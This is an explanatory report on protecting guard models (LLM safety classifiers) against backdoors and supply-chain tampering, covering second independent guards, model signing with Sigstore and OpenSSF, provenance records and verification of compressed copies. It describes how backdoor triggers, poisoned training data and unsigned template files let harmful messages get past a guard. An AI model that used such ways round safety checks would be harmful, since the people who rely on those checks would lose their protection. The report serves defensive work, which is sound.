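Further training is easier to arrange but less dependable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and training on adversarial examples made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and does not require knowing the trigger.

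Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it. An operator would probably notice that further training had no effect, which would be a good reason to reject the model.

### A second guard of independent origin

An operator can run a second guard without finding the trigger or changing any weights. The application sends each message to both guards and blocks it if either answers "unsafe". The trigger for one guard should have no special effect on the other, so a harmful message that contains it still has to pass a normal check.

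Suppose the retailer receives a million harmless messages a month and has two guards, each of which blocks 80% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. An attacker sends 100 harmful messages containing a trigger that always works on the first guard. All 100 pass if the retailer uses only that guard, but about 20 pass if it uses both. However, adding the second guard raises the number of harmless messages blocked each month from 10,000 to nearly 20,000 if the guards make different mistakes, and the retailer has to pay to run a second model.

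The retailer could avoid the extra blocking by using the second guard only to look for disagreements with the first. This could reveal the attack but would not stop it. The messages flagged only by the second guard would include about 80 from the attacker, along with thousands of ordinary disagreements. A random sample of 100 disagreements would probably contain at most one of the attacker's messages. Grouping the disagreements by customer would work better, because 80 from a single account would stand out. Those messages could also provide the labelled examples that Kaneko's method needs.

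#### What counts as independent

All of this depends on the two guards not sharing the backdoor, and a different name or publisher does not ensure that. Tong and colleagues used the same kind of poisoned data to train judges based on different models, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time with Mistral, 90% with Qwen and 79% with Llama. Two guards with different base models could therefore learn the same backdoor from one corrupted public dataset. Shared datasets such as WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 are obvious places to check for overlap.

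The guards should differ in their base model, their fine-tuning data and their publisher. Model cards do not always give enough detail to confirm this, particularly about training data. Running the guards in separate processes with separate credentials also helps, because an attacker who controls a shared framework can ignore both verdicts.

Tong and colleagues did not test a second guard, so the retailer's figures are only an illustration. Real guards also tend to miss some of the same difficult messages, and an attacker who knows about the second guard can add an ordinary disguise to get past it. The attacker would then need both a backdoor in one guard and a disguise that works on the other. A second guard is easiest to justify where a false "safe" alone can permit a serious action.

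## What provenance records and signatures prove

An operator who picks a second guard for its independent origin needs evidence of where both guards came from. Provenance records and signatures can supply some of that evidence. People often conflate four separate claims when they treat these records and signatures as proof that a model is safe.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
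| These files have not changed | A hash recorded earlier | Whether the files were good when someone recorded the hash |
| This person or company approved them | A signature | Whether the signer is the right one, and what they checked |
| This system built them from these inputs | A build attestation (a signed record of how software made a file) | Whether the inputs were sound |
| They behave as described | Tests | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried |

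A guard with matching hashes, a valid signature and an accurate build record can still let harmful text through, and an unsigned guard from a careless publisher may work well.

### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, is an industry body that publishes a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a way for organisations to check that the models they use are authentic and untampered. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

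1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder. It writes the file paths and hashes into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
2. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature and manifest go into a small separate file, usually called model.sig, so the model's own files stay as they were.
3. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, a public log records the signing. Nobody can quietly remove an entry from this log later.
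4. Before loading the model, the operator's software checks that the signature is valid. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest, in the order given by the project's documentation, *model transparency*.

A publisher can sign with a long-lived key or a company certificate. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an account instead, and the service ties a short-lived key to that identity. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says this design makes keys much easier to manage.

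The operator has to specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the launch announcement for version 1.0 of the signing tool, shows a command for checking a model that takes the signer's identity and the login service that confirms it. Without those two details, a valid signature shows only that somebody signed the files.

The log mainly helps the publisher. A publisher that monitors it can spot a signature in its name that its staff didn't make, according to *model transparency go*, the documentation for another version of the tool. An operator's software can also confirm that a signature is in the log, but the entry doesn't show whether the publisher meant to sign.

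#### What the signature covers

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on a common setup in which publishers sign the weights but not the templates and other supporting files. The attacker could change those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use prevented the attack.

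A signature in the OpenSSF format can cover the whole model folder. IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a signed general-purpose model on Hugging Face, has one 11-kilobyte signature file for its 17.6 gigabytes. IBM last updated the signature about a month after uploading the weights, when it also updated the README. This is consistent with a manifest that includes the README, since any change to that file would then require a new signature.

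Verification can also miss files added after signing. The signing tool has an option to ignore anything in the folder that isn't in the manifest, which Sigstore's *Releases* page lists among its changes. This is convenient if the operator's own software leaves notes or temporary files there, but an attacker could add a Python file or a pickle and the check would still succeed. Under NVIDIA's stricter instructions for verifying add-ons for AI agents, *signing agent skills*, an extra file should make verification fail. A guard operator has little reason to accept a weaker check, since temporary files can go in another folder.

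#### What checking costs

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) measured how much time hashing adds to a model download. For a 140-gigabyte model, hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1%. Reading them again after the download added 53%, because the server had to fetch everything from disk a second time. For a 14-gigabyte model, closer to the size of a typical guard, the second reading added about 13 seconds to a three-minute download, so speed is not a good reason to skip the check.

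The check also can't detect changes made after it runs. Kliukovkin's design verifies a model once, before the server starts, and he points out that another program with write access to the same storage could change the files afterwards. If only the main program restarts, it loads the stored files without a new check.

### Build records and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2, grades how far a user can trust a record of how software was built. The record names the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. At build level 1, the record exists but could easily be false. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and prevents the build steps from accessing the signing key. A compromised scanner like the one in LiteLLM's build system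 could still damage a level 3 build, but it should not be able to forge the record.

For a guard model, a good provenance record would show that a named service ran a particular training script on a particular base model and dataset. The OpenSSF signing library doesn't support this yet. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says the library aims to support signed provenance records in future releases. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current approaches lack an efficient way to bind records of training data cryptographically to the finished model. A publisher can record the hash of a dataset, but outsiders have to trust that the model was trained on it.

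An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's parts, such as its base model, datasets and software packages. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 and reached version 1.7 in October 2025. SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a signature, a build record and a bill of materials can all use the same signed format, so one tool could eventually check all three.

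An inventory is most useful after something has gone wrong, though its accuracy depends on the people who fill it in. If somebody found that WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety examples, had been corrupted for months, an operator with accurate inventories could search them for every guard trained on it. The operator could also check whether two supposedly independent guards share a base model.

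### Compressed copies

Many people run models that someone other than the original publisher has compressed. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the compressed copy, because compression changes the weights file and therefore its hash. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this signature shows only who made the copy. Someone who tampered with the weights during compression could still produce a valid signature.

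An outsider could settle this by repeating the compression and comparing the files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed for a fully documented rebuild, partly because GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler and processor type. For up to 148 of the repositories, though, both the original weights and any data used to guide the compression were available.

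They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They reproduced one file exactly using only the model cards. They reproduced seven on an ordinary Intel-type processor after adding two missing details: the precision chosen for each block of weights, and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These small rounding differences can change which compressed values the software picks.

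A rebuild can therefore differ from the original even when nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai also tried to distinguish tampering from harmless differences statistically. Their method could miss random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or about three million weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they used, and it failed to detect a small targeted edit. This check is worth relying on only when an untampered rebuild reproduces the original weights exactly.

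The problem is easy to fix in future releases. With the compiler setting switched off, two different types of computer produced identical files in all four compression formats tested, and the effect on the model's quality was too small to distinguish from zero. The person making the copy also has to publish the calibration statistics, because recomputing them from the same text gave slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

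A guard operator can avoid most of this by downloading the signed original and compressing it in-house. That removes the unknown third party, but the compressed guard still needs its own tests. Liu and Tsai note that in-house compression does not protect against an attacker who prepares the original weights so that honest compression brings out the bad behaviour.

### Who signs models, and who checks

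Several large publishers now sign models. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, and says the signatures cover weights, configuration files and tokenizers together. IBM signed all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to its *granite 4 bets big on small models*. Cohere announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face in *Securing AI supply chains* (October 2025). Red Hat signs some models it distributes as containers and, in its instructions, leaves customers to check the signatures themselves.

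OpenSSF describes a prototype at Google's Kaggle that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. This could spread signing quickly because authors don't have to do anything extra. But Kaggle would presumably also sign a model that an attacker uploaded through a stolen account.

Model signing is still new. IBM calls it "an experimental feature" and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks, which has already happened once. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives one method for Granite 4.2 and earlier, based on a Sigstore login, and another for Granite 5.0 onwards, based on a company certificate. An operator who had automated the old check would have to rewrite it. The signing tool's package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), labels the software as alpha, meaning an early version.

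There is less evidence about guard models. NVIDIA released a guard built on Llama 3.1 through NGC in October 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), so its signing policy should apply to that model. The signature would cover NVIDIA's finished guard but not how Meta trained the base model. On its security page, IBM promises signatures for Granite language models and also promotes Granite Guardian, but doesn't say whether the guard is signed. If a guard follows the OpenSSF standard, an operator can look for model.sig in its file list.

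Hugging Face shows a "verified" label beside individual changes in a repository's history. According to its documentation, a user can get this label by uploading a public key to their account and signing changes with the matching private key. The label is easy to confuse with a model signature. On the page for Qwen's Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, it appears next to a README update and is evidence of who made that update, though someone who took over the account could probably add their own key.

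Common loading tools don't check signatures by default. Hugging Face's sample code for IBM's signed Granite 4.1 model downloads and loads the model without opening the signature file. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that verification on the serving side "remains manual". He has proposed building verification into KServe, a widely used system for running models on server clusters, but the proposal was still under review. An add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat also ships, can check a model before a server starts, but only on servers that an administrator has marked for checking.

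For now, then, a publisher's decision to sign protects only those operators who set up the check themselves.

### Official guidance

American, British and Australian cyber security agencies recommend these measures. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published guidelines, co-signed by Australia and others, that advise developers to share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. Agencies from all three countries also issued the 2025 data-security guidance that recommends signing every revision of a dataset. A voluntary UK code of practice from January 2025 asks developers to publish hashes of model components so that others can check them.

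The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take suitable measures against corrupted training data and pre-trained components, but it doesn't specify signatures. The rule could cover a guard model inside such a system, but usually not one on a retailer's chatbot. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of commercial software to keep a bill of materials that lists at least the packages their product uses directly. The act's main obligations are due to apply from December 2027.

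The advice on hashes and signatures is mostly for developers. An operator who downloads a guard model benefits only if someone on their side checks the downloaded files against the published hashes or signatures.

### Three hard cases

#### An honest signature on a model trained on bad data

If a publisher unknowingly trains a guard on a public dataset in which an attacker has planted a backdoor, and then signs the guard, every check still succeeds. The files are unchanged, the right company approved them, and the build record correctly lists the corrupted dataset by its hash. These checks were not designed to detect backdoors, and tests for backdoors are unreliable.

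The records become useful once someone discovers the corruption. The dataset's hash identifies which guards used the bad version, and signatures identify every genuine copy of those guards, even under other names. The publisher can then tell its users which files to stop running, so each operator doesn't have to guess.

#### A release made with stolen publishing rights

How much a signature helps depends on what the attacker stole. An attacker who has only the password to the publisher's hub account can replace the guard's files but can't produce a matching signature. The attacker could still delete the signature file, so the operator's software has to treat a missing signature as a failure. Under Kliukovkin's proposal, the server doesn't start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. He accepts that this lets an attacker who controls the storage keep new servers from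 starting.

The same attacker could also replace the guard with an older version that still has its genuine signature. If the older version misses a disguise that the publisher has since taught the guard to recognise, the attacker can use that disguise without forging anything. Another model signed by the same company would also pass the check. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to compare the model's name and version as well as the signer, although his design doesn't yet settle how to make sure the version is current.

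If the attacker can also use the publisher's signing system, the malicious release gets a valid signature. The attacker behind the malicious guardrails-ai release used an employee's token to start the company's automated workflows. If one of those workflows had signed releases, the signature would have been valid. The publisher can spot an unauthorized signature in the public log, but only if somebody is watching it. IBM's newer certificate method does not depend on that log, so its customers may lose this protection. An operator who has pinned an earlier revision is safe from the malicious release until they change the pin.

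#### A valid signature from the wrong publisher

Anyone can sign a model. Whoever published the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its files with their own identity, and a tool that checked only whether the signature was valid would have approved them. The operator has to learn which identity to expect from a source the attacker doesn't control.

IBM's command for verifying the signature on Granite 5.0 accepts certificates that trace back to DigiCert, which issues certificates to many organisations. The command might therefore also accept a signature made with another DigiCert customer's certificate. To confirm that the signature is IBM's, the user also has to check that the output contains all three certificate fingerprints listed in IBM's instructions. A busy engineer who sees the command succeed could easily skip this check.

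NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate used to verify signatures on its agent add-ons from the same GitHub repository as the add-ons. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the add-ons, signatures and certificate together. A user who had saved the original certificate would notice the change, but a new user would not.

### Whether signing is worth the trouble

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that signing achieves little. It doesn't detect bad data, it fails if the attacker can sign, and it depends on a comparison that people forget to make. It would not have stopped the poisoned chat templates that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, because the attackers owned the accounts and could have signed their own uploads.

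Despite these limits, signatures reduce the number of people who can change a guard without the operator noticing. If the operator checks nothing, those people include the publisher's staff, everyone who has ever held the publisher's hub password, the hub's employees, anyone who breaks into the hub, and whoever runs the mirror or storage that the servers download from. If the operator checks signatures properly, they are mainly the people who can sign for the publisher. That group is much smaller, and the publisher can keep its signing system separate from its hub account.

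After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, new users had no earlier hashes to compare. Signatures would have solved that problem, because a first-time user can verify a signed model without having an older copy or relying on the hub's investigation. Signatures also suit updates better, because users can verify the signer of a new version on the day it appears, when it won't match any hash they have recorded. It is still sensible to use both, testing a new version once its signature is verified and updating the pinned hash only when the version is ready to go live.

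Signatures also let operators rely on tests that somebody else ran. When an independent laboratory publishes a guard's error rates, those figures apply to an operator's copy only if it is the same model with the same template and settings. Matching signed hashes establish that the files are the same.

### One release from publisher to production

Suppose a publisher releases a new version of the retailer's guard. This example assumes that both companies follow good practice, which few do today.

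The publisher trains the guard on a hosted service that records the training script and the hashes of the base model and data. If any of those inputs later turns out to be corrupt, the record shows that this version is affected. The publisher's staff then test the guard, sign the complete folder, and upload it. Google (2025) recommends verifying the signature at every handover, starting with this upload, which would catch a change made between training and publication.

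The retailer learned the publisher's signing identity from the publisher's own website when it first adopted the guard. Its software downloads the new version by commit hash and hashes the files as they arrive. It checks the signer, the model's name and the version number, and it rejects any file missing from the manifest. These checks catch a lookalike account, a stolen hub password, a breach of the hub and an old version presented as new, but not malware that the publisher's own system signed.

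For that reason, the guard first runs on an isolated machine with no credentials. An engineer compares the chat template and any code with the previous version. The retailer compresses the guard, runs it on labelled messages that nobody outside the company has seen, and sets a new threshold. These tests would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but probably not a backdoor.

The guard the retailer tested differs from the one the publisher signed. It has compressed weights, a new threshold and the retailer's own policy text, and it runs with particular versions of the surrounding packages. The retailer therefore makes a second manifest that covers all of these and signs it with its own key. The people who can edit the policy file cannot use that key, so they cannot loosen the rules after testing without being detected.

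Every production server checks the retailer's signature before it loads the guard, and refuses to start the guard if the check fails. The check catches files altered in the company's own storage and untested versions deployed by mistake. It also keeps all ten servers on the same revision.

Signatures can't help once the guard is running, because the weights are in memory and the signed files on disk may not match what the server is doing. Every hour, the retailer sends a few known harmful and harmless messages through the whole chatbot and checks which ones it blocks. This would expose a framework that ignores "unsafe" verdicts. The retailer also has staff read a random sample of the messages the guard passed, and runs a second guard to find disagreements. If an attacker's trigger arrives, one of those two checks is the most likely to catch it.
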